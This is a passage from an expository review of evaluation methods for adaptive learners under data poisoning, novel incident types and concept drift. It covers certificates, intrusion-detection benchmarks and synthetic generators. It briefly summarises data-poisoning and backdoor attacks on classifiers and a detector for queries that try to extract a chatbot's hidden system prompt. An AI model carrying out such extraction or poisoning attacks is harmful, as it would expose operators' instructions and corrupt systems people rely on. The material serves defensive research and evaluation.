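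Filters also discard valid records. Wang and colleagues tried thresholds that kept 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% or 100% of the clean data, and the error rate was mostly lowest at 70% or 90%. Tighter filters slowed learning too much, and looser ones let in too much poison. The filters relied on a clean starting sample that the attacker could not alter. In a stream that drifts, a filter fitted to such a sample may also reject valid records that reflect the new concept, so tests should measure the share of valid records it rejects both before and after a real change.

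### What can a certificate guarantee?

A learner that survives every attack in a test might still fail against a cleverer one. A certificate is a mathematical upper limit on the harm that any attacker within a given threat model can do. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, present what they believe is the first general method for certifying learners against attackers who watch the model and adapt.

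Let θ be the current model, θ′ the model after the next record, z the attacker's choice if that record is poisoned, and ℓ(θ) the harm. For any function λ of the model,

$$\text{long-run average of } \ell\;\le\;\max_{\theta,\,z}\Big\{\ell(\theta)+E[\lambda(\theta')\mid\theta,z]-\lambda(\theta)\Big\} .$$

The two λ terms cancel when summed over time, because λ(θ′) at one step equals λ(θ) at the next. Only the first and last values remain, and dividing by a large number of records makes their contribution negligible. The average harm therefore equals the average of the expression in braces, which cannot exceed its maximum. Finding a λ that gives a low maximum is the difficult part.

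In a simple example, the upper limit is close to the harm an attacker can actually cause. Suppose a learner estimates a quantity that is always 0 by moving its estimate θ 1% of the way towards each new value. Each value has a 5% chance of being poisoned, and the attacker can set a poisoned value to anything from −1 to 1. Let the harm be the squared error θ², and choose λ(θ) = 92θ². The formula then gives an upper limit of about 0.0030. An attacker who always sends 1 causes an average squared error of about 0.0027, so no adaptive attack could cause much more harm.

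Bose and colleagues rely on several assumptions:

- every record has the same chance of being poisoned, so the attacker chooses the content but not the moment
- the poisoned values stay within a fixed range
- the distribution of clean data does not change
- the limit applies to the long-run average, so harm can be higher for a while
- the calculations cover estimates of an average and linear classifiers.

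This threat model does not cover an attacker who concentrates 500 false labels within 2,000 records. A swap at record 4,000 also violates the assumption about clean data.

Bose and colleagues tested poisoning rates of 1% to 5% on two tasks, separating pairs of image classes and learning a score for language-model answers from human ratings. In the image tests, they tried two attacks that adjusted the poison to the current model and one that flipped labels, and none did more harm than the certified limit. They measured harm as hinge loss, which is at least 1 for every misclassified record. A certificate of 0.3 would limit the error rate to 30%, but a certificate of 1 or more would not limit it at all.

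The limit also depends on the clean data, which a builder does not know in advance. Bose and colleagues therefore chose the learner's settings on similar tasks, such as telling handwritten 4s from 9s, then tested them on telling 1s from 7s. Some settings made a learner much more vulnerable than others, so certificates can help a builder choose a step size even when the assumptions hold only roughly.

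### How much does the set-up change the result?

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) repeated published attacks on image classifiers, changing one part of the set-up at a time. They trained the classifiers on fixed data sets, not streams, but their findings are a warning for any poisoning test. An attack succeeded if the model gave the attacker's intended label to a chosen picture or to a picture carrying a small trigger pattern.

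| Attack | Success in the original type of set-up | Change | Success after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | Randomly flipped and cropped training pictures | 51% |
| Feature collision | 92% | Mirrored target picture | 7% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | Randomly flipped and cropped training pictures | 19% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | A more widely used network | 18% |

Model builders routinely flip and crop training pictures, so they could halve an attack's success rate without intending any defense. Schwarzschild and colleagues also varied the size of the data set while keeping the poisoned share at 1%, and success rates changed with no consistent trend across attacks. Evaluators should therefore report the number of poisoned records and the length of the stream as well as the percentage.

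Some of the original studies used only 10, 30 or 50 trials, sometimes with a single pair of classes. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials per test with randomly drawn targets, which still leaves a standard error of up to five percentage points. Their benchmark uses the same list of targets for every attack, so that none gets easier targets by chance. There was still no single ranking of the attacks. The Bullseye Polytope attack succeeded in 85% of trials on one data set when the attacker knew the model, in 8.5% when the attacker did not, and in 2.3% when the model was trained from scratch on the poisoned data.

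If an evaluator designs poison against one adaptive learner and replays it against another, the second may look more robust only because the poison wasn't designed for it. A fair comparison requires a new attack for each learner, with the same budget and computing time.

### Pairing poisoned and clean runs

Accuracy on a poisoned stream does not show how much of the error the poison caused. For this, the evaluator runs the learner twice with the same seed, once with the false labels and once without, and subtracts the results:

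$$d_s=\text{accuracy}_{\text{clean},s}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{poisoned},s} .$$

Both runs contain the same records in the same order, so a seed that produces an easy or hard stream affects both alike. Suppose accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of one percentage point in both conditions, and the two accuracies have a correlation of 0.9. The difference between paired runs then has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1 − 1.8) ≈ 0.45 points. It would be about 1.41 points if the two conditions used different seeds.

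The simulator needs separate random-number generators for the data, the attacker and the learner. If they share one, the attacker's first random choice shifts every later draw, so from then on the poisoned and clean runs contain different incidents even though they started from the same seed.

Scoring uses the true labels. If the attacker only changes labels, every record still counts because the inputs are genuine. If the attacker inserts invented records, scoring should exclude them, as Wang and colleagues do. The two runs should then be compared on the same genuine records instead of the same positions in the stream.

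Suppose an evaluator tests the attacker from the first table at several budgets, with and without a filter. The swap and the certificate faults are again left out. The figures below are illustrative and give extra errors compared with a clean, unfiltered run of the same seed, averaged over seeds:

| False labels | No filter, records 3,001–5,000 | No filter, records 5,001–10,000 | Filter, records 3,001–5,000 | Filter, records 5,001–10,000 |
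|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| 100 | 40 | 10 | 35 | 70 |
| 250 | 160 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| 500 | 420 | 250 | 150 | 110 |

Without the filter, 100 false labels cause 50 extra errors and 500 cause 670. The number of extra errors per false label rises from 0.5 to 1.3, so a test at one poisoning budget would have given a poor estimate of the harm at others.

On clean data (first row), the filter adds 100 errors. It still increases errors with 100 false labels and starts to reduce them at around 160. With 500 false labels, it prevents 410 errors. If the only possibilities are an attack of that size and no attack, the filter is worthwhile when the chance of an attack exceeds 100/(100 + 410), or about 20%.

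The columns for records 5,001 to 10,000 show the damage left after the poisoning stops. How long it lasts depends on how the learner forgets. Suppose one learner, as before, moves its estimate 1% of the way towards each new value, while a second averages all values so far. After 5,000 clean records, an attacker sends 20 poisoned ones in a row. The first learner's estimate moves 18% of the way to the attacker's value, but half of this shift disappears within 69 clean records. The second learner's estimate moves only 0.4% of the way, but takes about 5,000 clean records to lose half of that. The peak shift is about 45 times larger for the first learner. But added up over the next 5,000 records, the two shifts come to 18 and 14 times the distance to the attacker's value, so a test that reports only the peak would greatly overstate the advantage of the slower learner.

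## How is performance on unseen incident types tested?

In the running example, certificate faults begin at record 7,000 and fit none of the learner's five labels. Testing the learner on them requires care, because an incident type counts as new only if it was not used in training or tuning.

### New examples, altered examples and new types

An unseen record can be unfamiliar to different degrees:

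- A new example of a known type is one more record of a familiar kind, such as another time-out caused by a network fault. Any ordinary test set measures performance on these.
- An altered known type is a familiar incident with some features changed, as when an attacker slows down a password-guessing attack to avoid attention.
- An absent type has no examples in the training data at all.

Altered examples are easy to produce in any number, so security researchers sometimes use them as stand-ins for "zero-day" attacks, which defenders have never seen. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, describes starting this way and including attack types absent from training only as a check on the altered examples. Detectors that performed well on altered attacks missed most records of the absent types, and this mismatch became the subject of the study.

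Detectors can also be tested on a new network. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on one collection of network traffic and tested them on another. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, classified 95% and 99.8% of records correctly when trained and tested on the same collection, but only 38% and 40% when tested on the other one. The whole environment changed, and the cross-tests could use only the seven features that both collections share, so we can infer little from these figures about how the detectors would handle one new incident type on a familiar network.

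### Leave-one-type-out testing, step by step

The usual test for absent types removes each known type in turn:

1. The evaluator removes every record of one type from the data for training, tuning and threshold setting.
2. The detector trains from scratch on harmless records and the remaining types.
3. The evaluator sets the alarm threshold on separate harmless records, so that the detector flags a fixed share of them, such as 1%.
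4. The detector scores records of the removed type, and the evaluator counts how many it flags.
5. The evaluator puts the type back and repeats the procedure with the next one.

Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues (2021), in *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection*, call the result the zero-day detection rate. For a removed type z, of which the detector flags $TP_z$ records and misses $FN_z$, it is

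$$\text{Z-DR}_z=\frac{TP_z}{TP_z+FN_z}.$$

Performance on an unseen incident type is the recall on the type removed from training. Making sure that the type is really absent is harder, because information about it can leak in several ways.

Sarhan and colleagues suggest using the results to improve a model's settings and choose its features. This is sensible during development, but a builder who then reports improved scores on the same types has tuned the model to them. To avoid this, the evaluator can remove a second type from the training data for each test and choose the settings that score best on that type. Six types form 15 pairs, so this takes 15 training runs for each candidate setting, plus six final runs.

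Removing an incident type from the training data by its label leaves behind any of its records that carry a different label, and labelling errors are common in intrusion data sets. Zaro deleted 384,774 of about 2.1 million records, nearly all of them exact duplicates, and found only 28 with identical features but conflicting labels. Exact matching misses near-duplicates that differ by, say, a millisecond, so it helps to inspect the training records closest to the removed type.

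**Related types.** If two incident types are variants of the same thing, removing one from the training data leaves most of the information about it in the examples of the other. The evaluator can remove both and measure how far detection falls.

A language model's pretraining data may have included descriptions of the removed incident type, or even the data set itself. In *Jev-IDS*, Severo, Quincozes and Dias (2026) left certain attack types out of the examples they gave two pretrained models, but people outside the companies that built those models can't easily check the training data. With such models, it is safer to call a removed type "absent from the examples" than "unseen".

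### How four detectors handled altered and absent attacks

Zaro's experiment is useful because it measures both abilities with the same detectors, data and false-positive rate. Zaro used a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, which contains five days of network traffic. Each record, or flow, summarises one connection in 82 numbers. Two of the detectors, a random forest and XGBoost, combine many decision trees, and the other two, a 1D-CNN and an FT-Transformer, are small neural networks. Each detector labelled flows as either "attack" or "benign". Zaro set every threshold to flag 1% of benign flows and ran the experiment with five seeds.

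Zaro created altered attacks by changing up to 42 features that an attacker could influence, such as packet sizes and timing. The largest changes counted in the main score could roughly double a typical feature's value. Zaro used several search methods to look for the changes that best hid each attack, and the score is the lowest detection rate that any method produced.

For absent attacks, Zaro removed one of six families at a time. Denial-of-service (DoS) attacks overload a service, and their distributed form (DDoS) does so from many machines at once. Port scans look for open entry points, and brute-force attacks guess passwords. The remaining families were traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and attacks on websites. These are the average detection rates, in percent:

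| Test | Flows per seed | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks, altered | – | 99.7 | 99.7 | 90.9 | 94.6 |
| DoS absent | 5,000 | 98.8 | 97.9 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| DDoS absent | 5,000 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Port scan absent | 2,309 | 48.1 | 9.7 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Brute force absent | 2,080 | 57.3 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| Botnet absent | 221 | 94.0 | 20.6 | 28.5 | 17.6 |
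| Web attack absent | 32 | 58.8 | 8.7 | 16.3 | 6.2 |
| Mean of the six absent families | – | 76.2 | 40.2 | 25.8 | 22.8 |

Every detector did much better on altered attacks than on attacks of types absent from training. For the tree-based detectors, an exact search on a sample of flows confirmed that at least 99.8% of the attacks could not escape detection through any permitted alteration, so weak searches do not explain the gap. The random forest and XGBoost performed equally well on altered attacks, so a robustness score would not have helped a builder choose between them, even though the random forest detected nearly twice as large a share of the attacks absent from training.

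In the DDoS row, all four detectors caught every DDoS flow even though DDoS was left out of training, plausibly because the related DoS attacks remained. The neural networks did much worse in the reverse case, missing about 96% of DoS flows after training on DDoS. Weighting by the number of flows gives the two large, easy families more influence and raises mean detection to 85% for the random forest and 70% for XGBoost, so a report should say whether it averages over families or records.

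Some results varied widely between seeds. The FT-Transformer detected 88% of absent botnet flows in one run and none in the other four. The random forest detected more than 80% of port scans in two runs and about a quarter in the other three. Five runs are few for results this unstable. Each run also had only 32 web-attack flows, so each flow changes the detection rate by about three percentage points. Zaro draws no conclusions about the botnet and web-attack families individually.

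### Anomaly detectors, an "unknown" answer and new data

Zaro also tested two detectors that learn only from harmless traffic and so need no examples of attacks, again with 1% false positives. Isolation Forest, which flags records that are easy to separate from the rest, detected 10.5% of attack flows on average across the six families. An autoencoder, a neural network that flags records it cannot reconstruct well, detected 4.6%. Harmless traffic includes many odd flows, and an attack is flagged only if it looks odder than 99% of harmless flows.

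Both anomaly detectors look much better by AUROC, the probability that a random attack gets a higher score than a random harmless flow. Their averages were 0.88 and 0.90. XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.95 on port scans, which were absent from its training data, but detected only 10% of them because most scored above typical traffic but below the highest-scoring 1%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that would produce more alarms than a security team could handle.

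Zaro also retrained the two tree-based detectors to name the attack family and to raise an alarm when they were unsure that a flow was harmless. This is a simple open-set method, meaning one that allows for attack types it was not trained to name. Mean detection rose from 40% to 53% for XGBoost but fell from 76% to 67% for the random forest. More elaborate open-set methods might do better.

When Zaro trained on the earliest 70% of each family and tested on the latest 30%, the three detectors in this test did somewhat worse on families absent from training (70%, 37% and 18%). They also flagged 1.4% to 1.6% of harmless flows instead of 1%, so the threshold had started to become outdated within a few days of traffic.

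On a second data set, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the mean detection rate for attack families absent from training was 83% for the random forest, 71% for XGBoost and 29% for the 1D-CNN. Each model still scored lower than it did on altered attacks. XGBoost detected 4% of absent brute-force attacks in the first data set and 100% in the second, so a family's name is a poor guide to how hard it will be to detect as a new type.

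These detectors were all trained once and then stayed fixed, so the study doesn't test how well they learn a new type after it appears. Zaro lists other limits, including moderate model sizes and altered records that may not correspond to traffic anyone could send.

### Absent, rare or just hard to detect?

Sarhan and colleagues had found higher detection rates five years earlier. They trained models on UNSW-NB15, a data set of simulated traffic, leaving out one of its nine attack types each time. On average, a random forest detected 81% of the records of the omitted type, and a neural network detected 86%. Both did worst on "fuzzers", detecting 15% and 20%. The random forest's overall accuracy in the fuzzer test was still 97%, because most of the test set was harmless traffic.

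Unlike Zaro, Sarhan and colleagues did not hold the false-positive rate constant. When fuzzers were left out of training, the random forest flagged 0.06% of harmless records, compared with 0.33% to 0.38% when any other type was left out. A stricter threshold may therefore explain part of the low detection rate. Describing the same traffic with a different set of features raised detection of unseen fuzzers to 51% and 76%.

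They report that the types with low detection had more distinctive features, as measured by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one would have to move the records of one distribution to turn it into another. However, they compared the data without the removed type to the data with it. If the type makes up a share s of the larger set and nothing else differs, the distance for each feature is

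$$W\big(P,\,(1-s)P+sQ\big)=s\,W(P,Q),$$

where P describes the other records and Q the removed type. A type that makes up 10% of the records therefore appears ten times as distant as an equally unusual type that makes up 1%. Comparing P with Q directly would avoid this.

The effect of rarity can also be mistaken for the effect of novelty. In *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection*, Chakravorty and Elsayed (2026) tested six models on NSL-KDD, a revised version of the KDD99 attack data. Accuracy was at least 99.6% on a random split, in which every attack type appears in training, but only 77% to 80% on the official test set, which adds new types. They attribute the gap solely to the difference between seen and novel attacks.

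Their results by type suggest that absence from training only partly explains the missed attacks. XGBoost missed all 802 records of three absent types. It also missed all 1,231 records of a password-guessing attack that had 53 examples in the training data, and these made up 30% of the 4,119 attacks it missed. Yet it caught 99% of the records of saint, an absent type that resembles a common probing attack. Chakravorty and Elsayed observe that the failures concentrate in types that are absent or very rare in training. Separate scores for absent, rare and common types would show how much each contributes to the failures.

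Severo and colleagues used 2,000 records from the same test set. A random forest trained on all the training data detected 76% of attacks of known types and 26% of attacks of types absent from training. Isolation Forest, an anomaly detector trained only on normal traffic, detected 64% and 57%. Both flagged just over 2% of normal records, so Isolation Forest was clearly better on absent types here, the opposite of Zaro's result. Another random forest, trained on one example from each of five broad traffic categories, detected every attack of an absent type but also flagged about 764 of the 874 normal records, which would make it useless in practice.

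### What does near-perfect transfer show?

Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, test AdvGuard, which detects user queries that try to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. AdvGuard links each query to the most similar earlier one, and a classifier then judges the resulting network of links. In each test, the researchers kept one of four attack methods out of training. They report a mean recall of 99.98% on the held-out methods, with no false alarms.

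The four methods come from different research groups, but they may look much the same to this classifier because it receives only the strength and layout of the links, and all four tend to produce many similar queries. Another experiment supports this reading. It mixed attacks into three collections of ordinary conversations, and a statistical test for unusually high total similarity brought recall to 100% before the trained classifier was used. The classifier then reduced false alarms.

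The result is still valuable if future attackers also need many similar queries. It is much weaker evidence about attackers who need only one query, or who vary the wording enough to break the links. Nayan and colleagues expect highly varied queries to be harder to detect. They also chose settings such as the minimum number of linked queries by testing on attack data. Unless they repeated this choice for each held-out family, some information about that family may have leaked into the settings.

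An evaluator can check how distinct the incident types are by training a second classifier to tell them apart using the same inputs the detector receives. If that classifier does no better than chance, the detector can't distinguish the types either, and the test is closer to a test on new examples of a known type.

### Three stages for a learner that keeps updating

A detector that can answer only "attack" or "benign" may label a new attack correctly without recognising it as new. In the running example, every record is an incident and the learner has to name its type, so it has no catch-all answer like "attack" and needs a sixth possible answer, "unknown".

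For an adaptive learner, a type also stops being new once its first labelled example enters the training data. After the first labelled certificate fault, the type is only rare, so a single recall figure for all 300 certificate faults would mix results from before and after that point. Scoring three stages separately is clearer: flagging the type as unknown, handling it before labels arrive, and learning it afterwards without getting worse at the old types.

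Leave-one-type-out testing still works if the evaluator changes which type arrives late. In the running example, this takes six versions of the stream, each withholding a different type until record 7,000.

Suppose labels now arrive 500 records late and the stream contains no swap and no false labels. About 50 certificate faults and 450 incidents of the five older types then arrive before the first certificate-fault label. The figures below are illustrative.

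### Flagging the new type

Masud and colleagues (2011), in *Classification and Novel Class Detection in Concept-Drifting Data Streams under Time Constraints*, use three error rates. Of N records, $N_c$ belong to the new type. Let $F_n$ be the number of new-type records that the learner files under an old type, $F_p$ the number of old-type records that it calls new, and $F_e$ the number of old-type records that it files under the wrong old type. Then

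$$M_{\text{new}}=\frac{F_n}{N_c},\qquad F_{\text{new}}=\frac{F_p}{N-N_c},\qquad \text{ERR}=\frac{F_n+F_p+F_e}{N}.$$

Suppose the learner flags 30 of the 50 certificate faults as unknown and files the other 20 under old types. It also flags 9 of the 450 older incidents as unknown and files another 36 under the wrong old type. Then $M_{\text{new}}$ is 20/50 = 40%, $F_{\text{new}}$ is 9/450 = 2%, and the total error is 65/500 = 13%. If the same learner never answered "unknown" and got those nine older incidents right, its total error would be 86/500 = 17%. Total error would rise by only about four percentage points, although the learner would miss all of the new type instead of 40% of it.

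Of the 39 unknown flags, 30 (77%) are correct. If certificate faults made up one record in 100 instead of one in ten, only about 23% of the flags would be correct at the same rates. Chakravorty and Elsayed had this problem with a second data set, in which attacks made up about 3% of the test records. Their tree-based models flagged only 3.8% of normal records, but 57% of the alarms were false.

A learner may also do better if it can wait for a few similar records before deciding. Masud and colleagues therefore set a deadline for each decision. An evaluator should report the permitted delay, since a correct flag may not help much after the incident is over.

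### Handling it before labels arrive

Many novelty detectors set unknown records aside and look for groups of similar ones. Each group becomes a new, nameless category that later records can join. In *Evaluation of Multiclass Novelty Detection Algorithms for Data Streams*, Faria and colleagues (2015) score these groups by matching each one to the true type that contributes most of its records.

Suppose the learner forms two groups from its 39 flagged records. One contains 18 certificate faults and 2 older incidents, and the other 6 certificate faults and 1 older incident. Both groups match the certificate type. The remaining 12 flagged records, 6 certificate faults and 6 older incidents, stay unknown. The learner has therefore grouped 24 of the 50 certificate faults correctly, left 6 undecided and misfiled 20. The report should also give the number of groups per type, because an operator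 who sees one type split into two groups may think that two new problems have appeared.

Faria and colleagues average the share of unknown records over the types. With $U_i$ unknown records among the $N_i$ records of type i, and M types in all, the unknown rate is

$$\text{UnkR}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{U_i}{N_i}.$$

If the five older types are equally common, this gives (12% + 5 × 1.33%)/6, or about 3%. A separate combined error leaves out the unknown records. It averages each type's false-positive and false-negative rates and weights the types by how common they are:

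$$\text{CER}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{n_i}{n}\left(\text{FPR}_i+\text{FNR}_i\right),$$

where $n_i$ of the n classified records belong to type i. With errors spread evenly over the older types, it comes to about 7% here, although the learner misfiled 20 of the 44 certificate faults that it classified. The two measures need to appear together, because a learner can lower its combined error by leaving difficult records unknown. Results for the new type should also appear separately, since the older types dominate the average.

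The practical value of flagging an incident as unknown depends on how flagged and misfiled incidents are handled. If a technician needs 5 minutes to check each flagged incident and loses an hour to each misfiled certificate fault, 39 flags and 20 misfiled faults take 39 × 5 + 20 × 60 = 1,395 minutes. Without the "unknown" answer, 50 misfiled certificate faults would take 3,000 minutes. Misfiling is more serious if the learner trains on its own predictions while it waits for labels, because it then learns to treat certificate faults as examples of the old types.

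### Learning it without losing the old types

Once labels arrive, the evaluator can count how many labelled certificate faults the learner needs before its recall on that type reaches a chosen level, such as 80%, and stays there. Counting examples of the type is more informative than counting all records, because a rarer type needs more records to supply the same number of examples.

To measure what the learner loses, the evaluator runs it again with the same seed but removes the certificate faults from the stream. The loss for an old type j is the difference in recall on the same old-type records:

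$$\text{loss}_j=\text{recall}_{j,\text{without}}-\text{recall}_{j,\text{with}}.$$

Records 7,501 to 10,000 of the full stream contain about 250 certificate faults and 2,250 incidents of older types. If the learner gets 200 of the certificate faults right but loses four percentage points of recall on the older types, it makes about 90 extra errors on those. A loss of nine points would cancel the gain. Evaluators should list the loss for each type, because the learner could stop predicting a rare type with little effect on the average.

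Some loss of recall may be unavoidable. If expired certificates and database faults both produce refused connections, no learner can separate them perfectly using the error code alone. Training a model from scratch on a large sample of all six types gives a rough estimate of the recall lost to this overlap, and any further loss suggests forgetting.

A learner's performance on the stream cannot show whether it has forgotten an incident type that no longer appears. If storage faults ended at record 8,000, the learner could forget them completely without this causing any errors on later records. The evaluator can test for this by freezing a copy of the learner at record 10,000 and giving it newly simulated storage faults.

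## What do synthetic workloads leave out?

A simulator can produce storage faults on demand, at known times and with correct labels, which no real incident log can do. But whoever builds the simulator chooses what the faults look like and how they change, and a learner that does well on those faults may do much worse on real incidents.

### How common generators make data and drift

Three generators turn up in many drift experiments:

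- SEA gives each record three random numbers between 0 and 10. The label depends only on whether the first two add up to at most a threshold θ. Drift is a new value of θ, usually 7, 8, 9 or 9.5.
- Agrawal imitates loan applications. Each record has nine attributes, such as salary, age and house value, and one of ten fixed rules decides whether the bank approves the loan. Drift is a switch to another rule.
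- Hyperplane draws random numbers between 0 and 1 and sets the label according to whether their weighted sum $\sum_i w_i x_i$ reaches a threshold. Drift is a slow change in the weights, which tilts the boundary between the classes.

In their usual form, all three draw each record independently and keep the input distribution fixed when the concept changes. Most inputs are also independent of one another. *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections* (Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues, 2024) describes how age and years of home ownership are unrelated in the Agrawal generator, so some 20-year-olds have owned a house for 30 years. Salary doesn't depend on education either.

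The simplicity is useful because the experimenter can calculate exactly what changed. When SEA's threshold moves from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$, the share of records with a new correct answer is

$$\frac{|\theta_2^2-\theta_1^2|}{200}.$$

Moving the SEA threshold from 8 to 9 changes the labels of 8.5% of records, and moving it from 7 to 9.5 changes 20.6%. Komorniczak and Ksieniewicz (2022), in *Data stream generation through real concept's interpolation*, note that the experimenter can set the number of features and drifts and the length of a synthetic stream, and can regenerate the data instead of storing them. They also warn that an artificial problem may favour one model. SEA and Hyperplane are examples, since a straight line or plane separates their classes. A linear classifier can match that boundary exactly, but a decision tree that splits on one input at a time has to approximate a diagonal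 with steps.

Komorniczak and Ksieniewicz's own generator starts from a real data set, mixes its columns using random weights, and changes the weights at chosen times, suddenly or smoothly. The task's difficulty therefore comes partly from real records, but the mixed columns no longer have a meaning and the drift is still artificial. If the requested stream is longer than the data set, the generator repeats records, so the learner may be tested on a record it has already trained on.

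### Do results carry over to real data?

In their 2026 conference paper *Real vs. Virtual Drift*, Hinder, Brinkrolf and colleagues ran the same experiment on five synthetic streams, including SEA and Agrawal, and five real-world streams, including Electricity and Covertype. To separate real from virtual drift in the recorded data, they cut each real-world stream into batches and trained a model on each batch to predict labels from inputs. They could then label one batch's inputs with another batch's model, producing pure real drift by changing only the labelling model or pure virtual drift by changing only the inputs.

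They trained five kinds of classifier on 400 records and tested each on 200 records without drift, 200 with real drift and 200 with virtual drift. They repeated this 500 times per stream. On the synthetic streams, drift was very likely to lower the score, and real drift did more damage than virtual drift. On the real streams, both effects were much weaker, and virtual drift was slightly more harmful than real drift for every classifier except the linear support vector machine.

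A second experiment added 200 records from the other concept to the training set, as happens when a learner fails to discard old data. Under real drift, the extra records were harmful in over 85% of repetitions on more than half of the synthetic streams, for all but one classifier. On the three real-world streams without artificially flipped labels, they helped more often than they hurt. A learner that discards its memory after every alarm will therefore tend to look better on SEA than on data like these.

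The experiment has limits. The classifiers did not update, and with only 400 training records, another 200 help even if some are out of date. The "natural" drift in the real data included only what a random forest could learn from each batch, so subtle changes may have been lost. In two of the five real data sets, this drift was so weak that Hinder and colleagues relied on flipped labels instead.

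*Evaluating Data Distribution Based Concept Drift Detectors* (Kanniainen, 2023), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested two detectors that use only input data. One of them, SCD, in its best configuration detected the abrupt drifts in SEA and two Agrawal streams in the first possible batch, without false alarms. On Electricity it flagged every batch, and on monthly weather data it flagged about one in six batches, whether or not they contained drift.

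Part of this gap comes from the scoring. The real data had no marked change points, so Kanniainen counted a batch as drifting when a classifier's accuracy fell more than one standard deviation below the expected level. If a detector uses only the inputs, this method penalises it for missing changes in p(y|x) and counts a false alarm when it finds a harmless change in p(x). On airline data, a rank test from the other detector caught 76% of drifting batches with no false alarms, but only one batch counted as free of drift.

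The synthetic results are also puzzling. Hinder and colleagues note that the standard SEA and Agrawal streams contain only real drift, which a detector without labels should miss. Kanniainen's detectors found the SEA drift, so the inputs in that version probably changed as well. The generator's name alone therefore doesn't show what changed. Kanniainen's thesis also simplified both detectors, so it is better evidence for a general warning about synthetic tests than for the size of the gap.

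Another approach is to cause a known change in the physical world. In *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020), Souza and colleagues recorded insects flying past an optical sensor. Temperature affects how fast insects beat their wings, so arranging the recordings by temperature produces streams of real measurements that change in a known way. These streams still cover only one cause of drift.

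### Drift in a small part of the data

Standard generators apply a new rule to the whole population, but a real change may affect only one group of customers or one version of an app. Giobergia and colleagues modified the Agrawal generator so that the rule changes only for a random subgroup, such as applicants within certain age and salary ranges. For each subgroup size from 1% to 100% of the records, they ran 100 experiments, half of them without drift, and monitored a fixed decision tree with four error-based detectors.

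All four detectors were nearly perfect when the subgroup made up about 10% of the data or more, but none was satisfactory for much smaller subgroups. In one example, accuracy on a subgroup making up 2% of the data fell to zero, while overall accuracy fell by about two percentage points. These results probably overstate how well the detectors work, because Giobergia and colleagues tuned them on the same benchmark used to test them.

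The swap in the running example changes the answer for 20% of records, so it is easy to detect. If the two error codes made up only 2% of records, a learner with 90% accuracy would lose 1.8 points. The standard error of a 500-record window is 1.3 points, so the drop would be hard to distinguish from chance. An evaluator could find it by tracking accuracy separately for each error code, but each extra series adds opportunities for false alarms.

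### When the simulator contains the answer

Suppose an incident simulator gives every certificate fault a response time above two seconds, and we use it to test a detector that flags slow responses. The detector finds all of the faults. If the simulator makes only 60% of them slow, the detector finds 60%. In both cases, the measured recall equals the share of faults that the simulator was set to make slow. The test is circular because the same assumption defines both the faults and the method for finding them.

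Circularity is harder to notice in a larger simulation. *Reconstructive Authority Model* (Fernandez, 2026) proposes a gate that decides whether an autonomous system may carry out an action, such as a money transfer. The gate permits the action only if it can confirm four conditions: consistent identity, stable behaviour, regulatory compliance and an intact context. The simulation compares this gate (RAM) with two rivals. The first, attestation, cryptographically verifies part of the system's state and permits an action unless it finds a violation. The second is a version of attestation that receives extra outside data. The results below are for the case where both rivals can verify a tenth of the relevant state.

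| Method | Share of executed actions that were invalid | Share of invalid actions stopped | Share of valid actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | 0.423 | 0.145 | 0.053 |
| Attestation with outside data | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.111 |
| RAM | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

RAM executes no invalid actions and blocks no valid ones. Fernandez explains that it blocks no valid actions because its rule covers exactly the conditions that determine validity in the simulator, so the simulation compares the rule with itself. Even when the rivals can verify the whole state, 23.3% of the actions they execute count as invalid, because they accept an unknown condition, which the simulator's definition of validity excludes. Better observation would not remove this difference in definitions.

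The perfect score also suggests that the observation limit never applied to RAM. If RAM could see only a tenth of the state, it would have to stop many valid actions because it could not confirm their conditions.

The simulated drift has a similar problem. At each step, the simulator draws the type of drift from fixed probabilities, none of which Fernandez derives from data: 30% observable, 25% delayed, 25% hidden and 20% ambiguous. Hidden drift changes "emergent factors", which the published RAM rule never reads. If these factors could make an action invalid, RAM would miss them too, so its perfect score implies that the simulator's definition of validity does not include them. The 30% probability of observable drift also limits what attestation can observe directly.

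The paper gives 10,000 steps in its set-up and 100,000 in its results, both with seed 42. With 100,000 steps, chance moves a rate of 0.423 by only about 0.3 percentage points either way, so more seeds would barely change the table, though different assumptions could change it completely. Fernandez lists the idealised drift as a limitation and leaves tests on real workloads for later. The argument that verifying part of a state gives no information about the rest may well be right, but the simulation adds no independent evidence for it.

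### Spliced streams and overlaid labels

Joining several data sets can provide realistic records with known change points. *Binary Anomaly Detection in Streaming IoT Traffic under Concept Drift* (Carnier, Lahesoo and Fukuda, 2025) did this with three collections of traffic from internet-connected devices. Each stream had four phases, and each phase mixed harmless traffic with one type of attack. A random forest trained only on the first phase reached an average F1 of 0.638, compared with 0.988 for an adaptive random forest that kept learning.

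Carnier and colleagues first tried streams from a single data set, but the fixed forest performed well on the new attacks. They then alternated between data sets, attack types and class proportions to make the drift as strong as possible. The resulting test is demanding, but the fixed forest's failure on it is weak evidence of how often such a model would fail on a real network. Changing the data set also changes the network addresses, packet sizes and harmless traffic, so the learner may be adapting to a different test laboratory as much as to a new attack. A comparison that changed the data set but kept the attack type would separate the two effects.

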